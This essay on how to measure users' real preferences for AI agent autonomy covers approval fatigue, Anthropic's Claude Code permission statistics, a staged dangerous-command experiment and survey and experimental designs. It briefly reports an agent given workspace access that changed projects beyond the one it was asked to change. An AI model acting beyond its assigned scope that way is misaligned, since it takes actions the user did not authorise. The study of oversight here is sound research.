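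Complexity is another problem because people avoid or misjudge complicated options. Participation in savings plans was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds a plan offered. Approval prompts can be hard to understand too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the script run any code it contains, so someone who approves it hasn't necessarily agreed to what the script does.

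People with limited experience also make choices they later avoid. New credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and each time they pay a fee, their chance of paying it again the next month falls by a third. For most of them, paying a $30 late fee didn't show that they were happy to pay that much to be late. Agent users can make similar mistakes. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well.

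Marketing can also lead people to choose things that don't serve them. Some index funds charge ten times as much as others for nearly the same investment, partly because of effective branding. With agents, the company that sells the product also designs the screen that offers to give the agent more autonomy. When Anthropic changed its default, it told customers that business users with automated review submitted about 25% more code changes. It also said that people who had chosen a different setting might see a prompt asking if they wanted to switch. Those who agreed may have wanted the agent to have more autonomy or may have trusted the recommendation.

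The last condition is a choice that weighs downsides now against benefits later. In an example from Beshears and colleagues, a task takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later. The person gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate.

- Planned in advance, the task is worth ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1, so the person intends to do it.
- When the time comes, it is worth ½ × 6 − 4 = −1, so the person doesn't do it.

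Reading an approval prompt takes effort now and brings a benefit later, if at all. Maya might sincerely decide in the morning to read every request, then approve them unread all afternoon. A survey would record her plan and the agent's log would record her clicks, and she could reasonably say the plan was what she wanted.

People can also choose only from the options an agent offers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluated five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to approving requests one at a time was often an AI reviewer that users had little or no control over. Someone who wants to be asked only about irreversible actions can't show that preference by choosing either option.

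### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. A careful user would approve nearly all of those too. Suppose two people each see 1,000 prompts, 30 of which are for actions they wouldn't want if they understood them.

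| | Reads and understands every prompt | Refuses 30 prompts at random |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts approved | 970 (97%) | 970 (97%) |
| Unwanted actions refused | 30 of 30 | About 1 of 30 |
| Wanted actions refused | 0 | About 29 |

Two people can have identical approval rates even though one of them has almost no protection. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which actions each person wanted.

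Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than individual commands. That is probably part of the explanation, but programmers may also have more to object to in a plan, and they may reject one just to ask for a revision. The figures would be the same if they examined plans and commands equally carefully but disliked 39% of the plans and 3% of the commands.

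The difference between discussing a plan and approving each command still matters for surveys. Someone who wants to discuss the plan but doesn't care about the individual commands might answer yes to "Should the agent check with you before it acts?" and then turn off the approval prompts. The answer and the setting would both be accurate, because the question could refer to either plans or commands.

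Settings are better evidence than approvals in one respect. While manual approval was the default, people had to act to avoid it, so inertia can't explain their choice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

These figures don't show that most people want an agent to act without asking. The 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once. The 25% is a share of sessions, so frequent users affect it more. If one person bypasses prompts in 30 sessions and nine others leave them on in ten sessions each, 25% of sessions bypass prompts but only 10% of people do.

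Some users may also have allowed more than they realised. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic considers many of these rules practically the same as allowing any command, because they let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. Such a rule shows that the user was tired of approving Python programs, but not that they meant to allow everything a Python program can do.

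### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic also reported an experiment in which the right answer was much clearer. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. It is hard to believe that 86% of professional testers would, on reflection, endorse running such a command on a computer they cared about. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate is.

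It is weaker evidence of how often programmers protect their own work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no projects of their own to lose. Some may have assumed that nothing there could do harm, which would make approving the command reasonable. In the bank study by Schechter and colleagues, people using their own accounts seemed more careful than role players, though the evidence was uncertain. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation measured. This may have made them more careful than usual, or more eager to finish the task.

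Fatigue could explain why refusals fell during a session, but so could differences between people. People who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Randomly choosing when each person saw the dangerous prompt would help rule this out, provided the analysis still included people who finished early. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show it.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval as the default. This gave it an incentive to emphasise evidence that people review prompts badly, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. The figures also come from a single product, used mostly for software.

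People can do better in other conditions. In Yan's simulated day, people who were asked to approve every action blocked 60% of the overreach, with only 18 prompts to read, all in plain language. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered, but Yan's results suggest that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

### What programmers say about their approvals

*Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and a later survey. Among survey respondents, 47.7% said they read approval requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

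The interviews help explain why. One programmer said that agents lose their speed advantage if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said they had three hours to deliver some work and read nothing. This person's approvals would have shown that the deadline mattered more than checking the work at the time, but not that they generally wanted the agent to work without review.

*Let the Agent Do It?* warns developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Any assistant that learns permissions from past decisions could make this mistake. If Maya approves 50 requests while rushing to the airport, the assistant might infer that she never wants to be asked again.

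But approving routine requests without much thought can be sensible, as long as people recognise the risky ones and read those carefully. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete things or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. The tester experiment, though, suggests that people often can't recognise risky requests, or don't look closely enough to try.

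The survey also found that 22.4% of respondents preferred to be asked each time rather than give blanket permission. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that 38% of Claude Code users had never bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The comparison is only rough, because the two groups used different agents and the survey recruited people through professional contacts and online communities.

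People probably overstate how much attention they pay. The earlier six-week study of computer security found that most self-reports had no detectable correlation with behaviour, and someone who clicks without looking may not remember doing it. The researchers themselves think more than a third of their respondents had become less careful. Even people who read requests may not understand them, although 73% of the full sample of 115 believed they fully understood how their agents behaved.

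### More autonomy with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how Claude Code users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 supervised the agent as they gained experience. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
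| Turns that users interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervise, so the rise in automatic approval does not by itself show that they have stopped caring what the agent does. Newer users tend to check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. Across all users, the most common reason for interrupting was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

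A survey limited to approval prompts would miss this kind of supervision, because someone who says "no, it shouldn't ask me" may still intend to watch the agent closely. However, the rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily show greater vigilance. People who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, while people who have turned prompts off have to interrupt it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction.

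The rate of automatic approval could double as users gain experience even if nobody changed their behavior, because cautious people may quit. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 of them always approve everything automatically. If 50 of the 80 cautious people then stop using it, 20 of the remaining 50 use automatic approval, so the rate rises from 20% to 40%.

This kind of self-selection is a serious possibility because the experienced group used the agent unusually often. Anthropic published the study five months after the earliest sign-up date, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least five a day. People who use an agent that much may have wanted to give it more autonomy from the start.

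People's later sessions also used newer versions of Claude Code, which may have deserved more trust. Manual approval was still the default, so some people may have wanted automatic approval from the beginning but taken a while to find the setting.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People learned to trust the agent | The same people change their settings while the agent stays the same |
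| Cautious people left | Those who stayed were already using automatic approval in their first sessions |
| The product changed | New and experienced users change their settings soon after the same update |

Experience could also mislead people. Beshears and colleagues generally give more weight to experienced people's choices, because feedback helps people correct mistakes. A credit card holder who pays late soon sees the fee, but harm from an agent may be too rare for people to learn much from it. If one approval in 1,000 causes serious damage, about 61% of people will have seen no damage after 500 approvals. They might reasonably feel safer each week, although the risk hasn't changed.

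On the other hand, people may let an agent do more because it has become better. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. An employee who asked for close supervision in August could have wanted much less by December without being wrong either time.

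### The tasks workers want automated and the tools they use

The records so far come from people who already use a coding agent. Surveys can also include people who don't, and their answers can differ greatly from usage data. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks in their own jobs. Their main question, answered on a scale from 1 to 5, was almost the same as the one Wheeler and colleagues later used.

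Before answering, workers considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared losing their job. They also had to confirm they knew the task. These steps make the answers somewhat more considered than quick reactions. The average answer was above the midpoint for 46.1% of the 844 tasks.

Shao and colleagues then compared the answers with usage data from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.ai, for December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of usage. They suggest that usage data overrepresents early adopters and particular kinds of jobs, and so misses what many other workers need.

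That is plausible, but the 1.26% figure is a share of total usage, so it depends on how many people work in each occupation. If all 10,000 people in a small occupation use a chatbot, they are far outnumbered by the 150,000 users in an occupation of 1.5 million where only 10% use one. The figure therefore doesn't show that people fail to use AI for the tasks they want automated.

The survey and the usage data also describe different products. Workers imagined a system that could do the whole task, whereas the usage data came from a chatbot that often couldn't. AI experts' ratings of what the technology could do correlated only weakly (0.17) with what workers wanted. Companies weren't necessarily building what workers wanted either. Shao and colleagues matched companies backed by Y Combinator, an investor in young startups, to the tasks in their survey, and 41% of the matches were to tasks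 that workers had relatively little desire to automate. Usage also depends on which tools exist and, for some people, on which ones their employer has approved.

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that workers in their survey may not know what AI can do, and that some may hide their views because they fear for their jobs or worry about surveillance. A better test would be to track each occupation as suitable tools become available and check whether the share of workers using them rises fastest where workers had said they most wanted automation.

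It would also help to compare what one group of people say they want with how the same group uses agents. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) drew on both kinds of data, combining a survey of 132 engineers and researchers with interviews and records of Claude Code use inside the company. Studying a single company avoids comparing occupations of different sizes, but employees of an AI company are not typical workers.

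### Three readings of a mismatch

Suppose 70% of people say in a survey that an agent should ask before it deletes a file, but 60% of the same people later turn off its deletion prompts. At least 30% must have said they wanted the agent to ask and then turned the prompts off. This could mean the survey was wrong, people were careless when they chose the setting, or the survey and the setting measured different things.

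| Reading | What may have happened | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The survey was wrong | People imagined wanting prompts, then found that they didn't need them | After seeing what the agent deleted, people keep the prompts off |
| The behaviour was careless | People wanted the protection but were tired, rushed or confused | People are surprised by what the agent deleted and turn the prompts back on |
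| They measured different things | People pictured family photographs in the survey, but the agent mostly deleted temporary files | The mismatch shrinks when the survey asks about the files the agent actually deleted |

More than one interpretation can be right, even for the same person. For example, Maya might have overestimated how much she wanted prompts for temporary files, then carelessly turned them off for her photographs as well.

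Asking people whether they are happy with their settings may not reveal carelessness. Yan found that people reported high levels of control under all three permission systems, although those who set their own rules blocked much less overreach. Researchers would learn more by showing people particular actions and asking whether they had meant to allow them. These answers could also mislead, because people more readily regret a deletion that caused trouble than an equally risky one that didn't.

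Removing the default can help show how much of the behaviour was passive. Beshears and colleagues describe a company that required new employees to choose whether to join its savings plan. The enrolment rate was between the rates under opt-in and automatic enrolment, slightly closer to the latter. An agent could require each new user to choose between prompts and automatic approval. If most people who had kept the old default chose something else, their old settings were poor evidence of what they wanted.

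Some people may not have a settled preference. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* asks what someone prefers if they end up with one outcome when they have to opt in and a different one when they have to opt out. *Debiasing or regularisation?* explains that economists long assumed preferences don't depend on irrelevant details of how people choose, but behavioural research has found that they often do. If Maya turns prompts on when a screen mentions safety and off when it mentions speed, neither choice is an obvious standard for judging her survey answer.

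Beshears and colleagues think governments should stay out of a decision when different measures of people's preferences conflict. A developer can't stay out in the same way, because the agent must still either ask or act when a user has made no choice.

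## Which study designs would give more valid answers?

Developers who have to choose that default could get better evidence than ordinary surveys or usage logs provide. Some improvements only add a sentence to a questionnaire, while others require a working agent and money for it to spend. Economists have tested the questionnaire changes most, but nearly always on questions about prices.

### Warnings, oaths and follow-up questions

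The most popular remedy is cheap talk, a short text that warns people about hypothetical bias before they answer. The original 1999 version described the bias, explained why it might happen and asked people to answer as if the choice were real. In a recent study of meat patties, participants read that 80% of respondents in an earlier survey had said they would buy a product, but only 43% bought it once it was on sale.

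*Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) pooled 67 studies and found that cheap talk lowered stated values by about 20% on average. The estimates by Atozou and colleagues imply that it cuts the ratio of hypothetical to real values by about 25%. Either reduction would remove much of the usual overstatement for ordinary purchases, but cheap talk failed in many individual studies. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) examined 12 studies that tested a cheap talk warning and published its text. The warning worked in three, had mixed results in four and failed in five. The texts that worked included one of 36 words, and those that failed included one of 392.

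Penn and Hu found that cheap talk works better when the bias is larger, so some of these studies may have had little bias to remove. Warnings can also overcorrect. In one experiment that Haghani and colleagues describe, people who read a warning before deciding whether to buy a tree were more sensitive to its price than people who really paid.

The bigger problem with using these warnings in studies of agents is that they usually tell people which way they are likely to err. That makes sense for prices, but nobody knows whether people overstate or understate the autonomy they would give an agent. Telling respondents that people ask for more approval prompts than they want would probably lower demand for prompts even if the claim were false. A fairer warning would mention both errors. It could say that some people ask to approve everything and then stop reading the prompts, while others say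 they trust an agent but stop trusting it when it touches their own files. Researchers would still have to test whether such a warning makes answers more accurate.

Honesty oaths, in which people promise to answer truthfully, have a similarly uneven record. Of the five choice experiments with oaths that Haghani and colleagues list, two found lower stated prices, two found no change and one had mixed results. None of the five compared the answers with real payments, so the lower prices weren't necessarily more accurate.

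The evidence that oaths reduce lying is better. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025), 21,506 people played a game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Ten of the 21 oaths tested raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The average effect in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* was small, and in one of its studies the oath made people less honest.

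But people can give wrong answers about agents without lying. *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* found that an oath made online workers less likely to tell the biggest possible lie, but had a negligible effect on shirking. An oath might help when people have something to hide, such as a wish for the agent to exaggerate an insurance claim. It probably won't help someone who has never thought about whether an agent should see their passport.

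Certainty questions deal with that person more directly. After each answer, researchers ask how sure the respondent is, often on a scale from 0 to 10, and then count unsure yeses as noes. The estimates by Atozou and colleagues imply that this cuts the ratio by about 47%, compared with about 25% for cheap talk. A cut that large can turn an overstatement into an understatement. In their data, the median ratio without any remedy was 1.58, which a 25% cut would lower to 1.19 and a 47% cut to about 0.84. Haghani and colleagues also describe a study of flood protection in which adjusting for uncertainty raised the stated values instead of lowering them.

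Counting unsure people as noes is reasonable for purchases, because people who are unsure often keep their money. Permissions have no such obvious default. Suppose 60 of 100 people say an agent may rebook their flight without asking, but 20 of the 60 are unsure. The other 40 want it to ask first, and 15 of them are unsure. If researchers count everyone who is unsure as wanting to be asked, 40% would allow the rebooking. If they count everyone who is unsure as allowing it, 75% would. Reporting that range is more informative than reporting 60%, because it shows how much the result depends on the unsure people.

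Researchers can also tell people that their answers will influence a real decision. In theory, people do best by answering truthfully if they believe their answers might affect both what happens and what they pay. In a tree-planting experiment that Haghani and colleagues describe, hypothetical values matched real payments only among people who thought their answers had more than a weak chance of influencing policy. Simply telling people that their answers matter has had mixed results. In a study of renewable energy, people who believed their answers would affect policy said they would pay more, while those who believed they would have to pay said they would pay less.

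A developer could promise to set up each respondent's own agent according to their answers, so that respondents would have to use the agent they chose. This would be better than truthfully telling them that the most popular answer will become the default in the next version, because that could encourage strategic answers.

Another inexpensive remedy is to base the question on something that has happened to the respondent. In a study of commuters, questions based on each person's real trip produced values of time statistically indistinguishable from those implied by real choices, while standard questions produced values that were too low. A delegation survey could ask, "You moved a meeting with your manager last Tuesday. Would you have let an agent do that without asking?" The respondent would then know things that a one-line scenario leaves out, such as how the manager reacts to changes.

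Haghani and colleagues list remedies as having worked in 36 of 56 studies. Those 36 include all 11 studies that combined survey answers with data on real choices, which is unsurprising because the real choices were part of the estimate. Of the other 45 studies, only 16 compared the remedy with more realistic choices, and it clearly worked in eight. Most of the rest checked whether stated values moved in the expected direction. Researchers can't use that test for questions about an agent's autonomy until they know which direction to expect. The better wordings take so little effort that they are worth using anyway, but a survey that uses them still needs a comparison with real decisions.

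### Carrying out one answer

Researchers can make every answer in a series count by carrying out just one, picked at random. In *Can immersive virtual reality be an alternative world*, Nakajima and Mukai (2026) gave 227 students 1,100 yen each. In each of nine rounds, students chose one of three breakfast cereals at different prices or chose to buy nothing. The researchers then carried out the choice from one randomly picked round. A student who had chosen a 700-yen bag in that round left with the cereal and 400 yen. Since any choice might be the one carried out, it was in students' interest to treat every choice as real.

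In an agent study, participants could make 20 decisions about what an agent may do with a small budget, knowing that the agent will act on one of them. All 20 answers would have real stakes, and the researcher would pay for only one purchase.

The risk is that each decision feels too unlikely to matter. In the £5 dictator game described earlier, people with a one-in-ten chance of real payment behaved much like those with no chance. However, most people in that group knew they would probably have no decision carried out, whereas every student in the cereal study had one carried out. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the agent will act on one of two decisions and others that it will act on one of 20. Fitzgerald defines stakes as a probability, which allows this comparison, and recommends that experiments keep real stakes, either for every choice or with some probability.

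Many studies of people working with AI don't do this. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with an AI's help. Of the 88 that described how they paid people, 41 mentioned only a fixed payment. Even a bonus may reward the wrong thing. One for accurate forecasts gives people a reason to think about the forecast but doesn't make them bear the consequences of an email an agent sends.

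### Putting a price on control

Economists use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure to measure what people would actually pay for something like a mug, and it could also measure what they would pay to keep control over an agent. Suppose Maya has $20 from a study, and an agent is about to use some of it to buy her a phone charger. The agent will buy the charger without asking unless she pays for an approval prompt. She states the most she would pay for the prompt, and the researcher draws a price at random between $0 and $5. If the price is no higher than her answer, she pays that price and gets the prompt. Otherwise she pays nothing and the agent buys the charger without asking.

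The table shows what happens if the prompt is really worth $2 to her. Each entry is the value of the prompt minus what she pays for it.

| Price drawn | She says $1 | She says $2 | She says $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | Gains $1.50 | Gains $1.50 | Gains $1.50 |
| $1.50 | No prompt, $0 | Gains $0.50 | Gains $0.50 |
| $3.00 | No prompt, $0 | No prompt, $0 | Loses $1.00 |
| $4.50 | No prompt, $0 | No prompt, $0 | No prompt, $0 |
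| Average over all prices from $0 to $5 | $0.30 | $0.40 | $0 |

Her answer decides whether she gets the prompt, but not what she pays for it, so she does best by telling the truth.

Some people would rather pay to avoid being prompted by an agent. The researcher should therefore first ask whether each person would choose an agent that prompts them or one that doesn't if both were free, then ask how much they would pay to get their choice instead of the other. If amounts for having prompts count as positive and amounts for avoiding them as negative, the average would show whether people value control or convenience more, which rewording the questions can't establish.

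Researchers can measure effects in the same way. Fitzgerald's example is to randomly vary one feature of a product and compare the average prices people state for each version. If people would pay an average of $0.60 for a prompt before a refundable purchase and $1.90 before a nonrefundable one, the lack of a refund adds $1.30 to the value of control.

The procedure is unfamiliar, so participants would need to practice with something simple, such as a pen. They would also need to pay real money, because Atozou and colleagues found no detectable overall reduction in hypothetical bias from question formats that are incentive-compatible in theory. Even then, the study would measure only the price participants put on one prompt about a $20 budget. It wouldn't show what they would pay for control over their savings, or how they would feel about the fortieth prompt of the day.

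### Letting the agent act on people's own things

A price still differs from the settings people choose in a product. A closer test is to have participants set up an agent that then buys something they will receive. They might set a spending limit, choose which data the agent can see and decide when it must ask them first. The researcher has to make sure that these settings can affect the outcome. If the agent never comes across a tempting nonrefundable offer, for example, participants lose nothing by forbidding such purchases and risk nothing by allowing them.

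Haghani and colleagues sort choice data into five levels of realism. Their examples come from transport, but each level has an equivalent for agents.

| Level | Transport example | Agent equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An online survey about routes | A vignette study |
| 2 | A driving simulator with real tolls | An agent that spends money from the study |
| 3 | Assigned trips in the participant's own car | Assigned tasks on the participant's own accounts |
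| 4 | Routes that drivers report or agree to have tracked | Logs from users who know that researchers are studying them |
| 5 | Routes inferred from mobile phone data | Logs of ordinary use that researchers don't influence |

They argue that researchers shouldn't wait for perfect data on true preferences, because comparing two levels can reveal a bias. A developer who can't run a study on people's own accounts could still look for bias by comparing how people respond to a vignette with how they respond to an agent that spends $15.

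Tasks on people's own accounts add the background and consequences that role play lacks. To limit harm, researchers could restrict the agent to actions that people can undo. It might archive emails, move calendar entries that involve nobody else, or hold each outgoing message for ten minutes so the participant can cancel it. Such a study would provide little evidence about irreversible actions, but it would give a good estimate of how much supervision people want for everyday ones.

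Some people will refuse to connect their accounts, and they are probably more cautious than the rest. The researcher should count the refusals and ask these people the survey questions anyway. If 30 of 100 people refuse and 35 of the other 70 let the agent archive emails without asking, that is 50% of those who took part but only 35% of everyone invited.

### Asking again after people have used the agent

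Preferences can change with use, so researchers should ask the same questions before people start using the agent, after a week, and after two or three months. The agent should stay the same during that time, or some participants should keep the old version if it is updated. Researchers should also follow up with people who stop using the agent. Without these steps, a better agent or the loss of cautious users could look like growing trust.

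Answering the first questionnaire could affect what people do later. Someone who has just said that an agent should always ask may feel obliged to choose that setting. A randomly chosen group should therefore skip the first questionnaire. If their settings match everyone else's, answering it probably didn't affect people's choices.

This design can also test predictions about individuals, because the same people give answers and then make decisions. About 135 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24, the size found in the human-shock experiments. To show that a questionnaire is also useful, researchers should record at least ten decisions per person and check whether an agent that follows each person's answers makes fewer mistakes than one that treats everyone alike.

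Researchers should ask about particular actions to find out whether people endorse what the agent did. For example, a participant might see that the agent declined a dinner invitation on Tuesday, then answer "Did you mean to allow this?" and "Should it do the same next time?" Researchers should also ask about times when the agent stopped for approval, since people may regret an interruption as much as an action. For some actions, they should ask before the participant knows the outcome, so that they can separate objections to the agent's decision from disappointment at bad luck.

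A participant who gives the same verdict a month later, after seeing the reasons for and against the action, is fairly close to stating a considered preference. But the verdict applies only to the kinds of action the person has experienced.

### Harms that researchers can't make real

Researchers can't ethically let an agent leak someone's medical records or empty their bank account to see how the person reacts. But developers most need to know what people want in cases like these, so researchers need substitutes for real incidents.

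Researchers could test small losses of several sizes. If people become more cautious as the possible loss rises from $2 to $10 to $25, they will probably be even more cautious at $2,000, but the experiment can't show by how much. Researchers could also have participants create something worth keeping, such as a family recipe collection that takes an hour to put together. If an agent deleted it by mistake, the loss would be real but limited, and the researchers could restore a hidden copy afterwards.

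Researchers could also stage a danger, as Anthropic's vendor did by showing testers a harmful command that would never run. This requires some deception, so participants need an explanation afterwards and a chance to withdraw their data. It also works only if participants believe the danger is real, which many students in the mouse experiment doubted, so researchers should measure that belief.

Neither of two relevant studies shows that more vivid or detailed scenarios consistently give more valid answers. Nakajima and Mukai ran their cereal experiment partly with real shelves and partly with virtual-reality headsets, and found no significant difference in what students would pay for any of the cereals. But the students bought real cereal in both versions, so the study doesn't show that virtual reality can make an imaginary loss feel like a real one. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional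 but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compared four styles of written scenario with five field studies. The scenarios predicted the direction of an effect better than its size, and more complex or more specific scenarios were not consistently more accurate.

To study the worst harms, researchers have to combine vignettes with experiments on smaller losses and interviews with people whose agents have done real damage. If all three favor caution, a developer has good grounds for making agents cautious by default, but still can't estimate precisely how many people want that.

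### A complete design

Suppose a developer wants to know how much more often people want an agent to ask first when its action is irreversible. A vignette survey of 10,000 people could cover dozens of tasks cheaply. A second experiment would then test the survey's accuracy on one task by randomising the stakes and whether the action is irreversible.

In this experiment, participants decide whether an agent should buy them a $15 household item as soon as it finds a match or ask first. Half learn that the shop gives refunds, and half learn that the sale is final. Within each half, the purchase is real for some participants. The others are told plainly that the agent will buy nothing, rather than that the purchase is "hypothetical", because that word leaves some people thinking they might be paid.

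The two versions should show identical screens until people have answered, so that they differ only in their stakes. The versions in Hüholt and Szech's donation experiment differed in other ways too. Being asked should also have a real downside. Participants who choose to have the agent ask them first would get a message later that day, and the agent would buy nothing if they didn't reply within two hours.

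The experiment has four groups, or cells, of n people each. When about half the people in a cell say yes, the variance of the proportion who say yes is about 0.5 × 0.5 / n, or 0.25/n. The variance of the difference between two independent results is the sum of their variances.

- The effect of irreversibility with one kind of stakes compares two cells, so its variance is 2 × 0.25/n = 0.5/n.
- The effect bias compares two such effects and uses all four cells, so its variance is 4 × 0.25/n = 1/n.

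The standard error is the square root of the variance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). For an effect bias of 10 percentage points, or 0.10:

0.10 = 2.8 × √(1/n), so n = (2.8 / 0.10)² = 784

The experiment therefore needs 784 people per cell, or 3,136 in all. Detecting a simple effect of the same size requires only 392 people in each of two cells, or 784 in all.

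| Size of the difference | People needed to detect a simple effect | People needed to detect an effect bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3,136 | 12,544 |
| 10 points | 784 | 3,136 |
| 20 points | 196 | 784 |

An experiment can therefore be large enough to show that irreversibility matters but far too small to show whether the survey measured its effect correctly. With 3,136 people, the same experiment could also detect an average bias of about 5 points.

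The real purchases would cost $23,520 (1,568 × $15). Researchers could cut this to $15,000 by putting about 1,815 people in each hypothetical cell, where extra answers are cheap, and only 500 in each real one. They would still need at least 392 people in each real cell, however many survey answers they collected.

A study would need even fewer participants if each one decided about both a refundable and a final-sale item. If people's two answers correlate at 0.5, a total of 784 participants would be enough. But seeing both versions could exaggerate the effect of the difference by drawing attention to it. This design suits a product that shows people such options side by side.

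### Correcting or discarding the survey

Suppose the experiment with 784 people per cell gives these results.

| | Refundable: wanted to be asked | Final sale: wanted to be asked | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real purchase | 30% | 62% | 32 points |
| Hypothetical purchase | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

The effect bias is −12 points (95% interval about −19 to −5), so hypothetical answers understated how much irreversibility matters. The developer no longer needs the survey for household purchases, because the estimated effect from the real cells is 32 points (interval about 27 to 37), which is more precise than any corrected survey estimate would be.

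A correction is useful only for tasks that the experiment didn't cover. If the large survey found that irreversibility adds 15 points when an agent cancels a subscription, adding the 12-point correction for purchases would give an estimate of 27 points. The interval would extend at least 7 points on each side, and the estimate would be right only if the bias is the same for subscriptions as for purchases. Researchers can test that assumption by repeating the experiment with one or two other tasks, such as sending an email.

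With results from many tasks, researchers could estimate how hypothetical answers relate to real choices, instead of subtracting one number to correct for bias. In *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*, Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues propose using that relationship to predict the effect of a change that nobody has yet made. They also suggest including people's answers about motives such as temptation and social image, which may be related to the bias. In studies of AI agents, asking people how responsible it would look to approve each of the agent's actions might help in the same way.

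Before seeing any results, the researchers should decide how much effect bias they can tolerate and what they will do with the survey in each case. If the limit is 10 points, they could apply the first of these rules that fits.

| Result of the experiments | What to do with the survey's estimates of effects |
|---|---|
| The whole interval for the effect bias lies between −10 and 10 points in every task tested | Keep them for similar tasks |
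| The interval excludes zero, and the bias is similar in every task tested | Correct them and widen their intervals |
| The bias differs greatly between tasks, or the survey gets the direction wrong | Discard them |
| The interval includes zero but extends beyond 10 points | Leave the question open and collect more data |

To pass the first rule with 784 people per cell, a survey's estimated bias has to be within about 3 points of zero, because the interval extends 7 points on each side. An estimate can fail the rule and still not differ significantly from zero. Even a survey with no effect bias has only about a 60% chance of passing. Researchers who want to show that a survey is accurate therefore need a larger experiment than those who only want to catch a serious error.

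Few developers need the full design for every question. The table gives the cheapest adequate design for each kind of prediction, assuming the participants resemble the people who will use the agent.

| What the researcher wants to predict | Cheapest adequate design | What the result would justify saying |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a feature makes people more or less cautious | A vignette survey that changes one feature at a time, with a small check using real stakes | "Irreversibility probably makes people want more prompts" |
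| How much a feature matters | An experiment that randomises both the feature and the stakes | "Irreversibility adds about 32 points for $15 purchases" |
| How many people will delegate a task | An offer of a working agent to people who have that task to do | "About 40% of people offered this agent used it for this task" |
| What keeping control is worth | The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure with real payments | "People would pay an average of $1.90 to approve this purchase" |
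| What instructions people give | Instructions typed into the product, with one of the agent's resulting actions carried out | "The agent's action matched people's own choice 70% of the time" |
| What permissions people set | A required choice of settings on their own accounts, limited to reversible actions | "Half of those invited let the agent archive emails without asking" |
| What one person will do | A questionnaire followed by at least ten real decisions from the same person | "Following people's answers prevents more mistakes than one default for everyone" |
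| Whether people are satisfied afterwards | Questions about particular actions and interruptions soon after they happen | "People had meant to allow 90% of these actions" |
| What people want on reflection | Repeated questions over several months of use, with a review of what the agent did | "After three months, most people still endorsed this setting for these tasks" |
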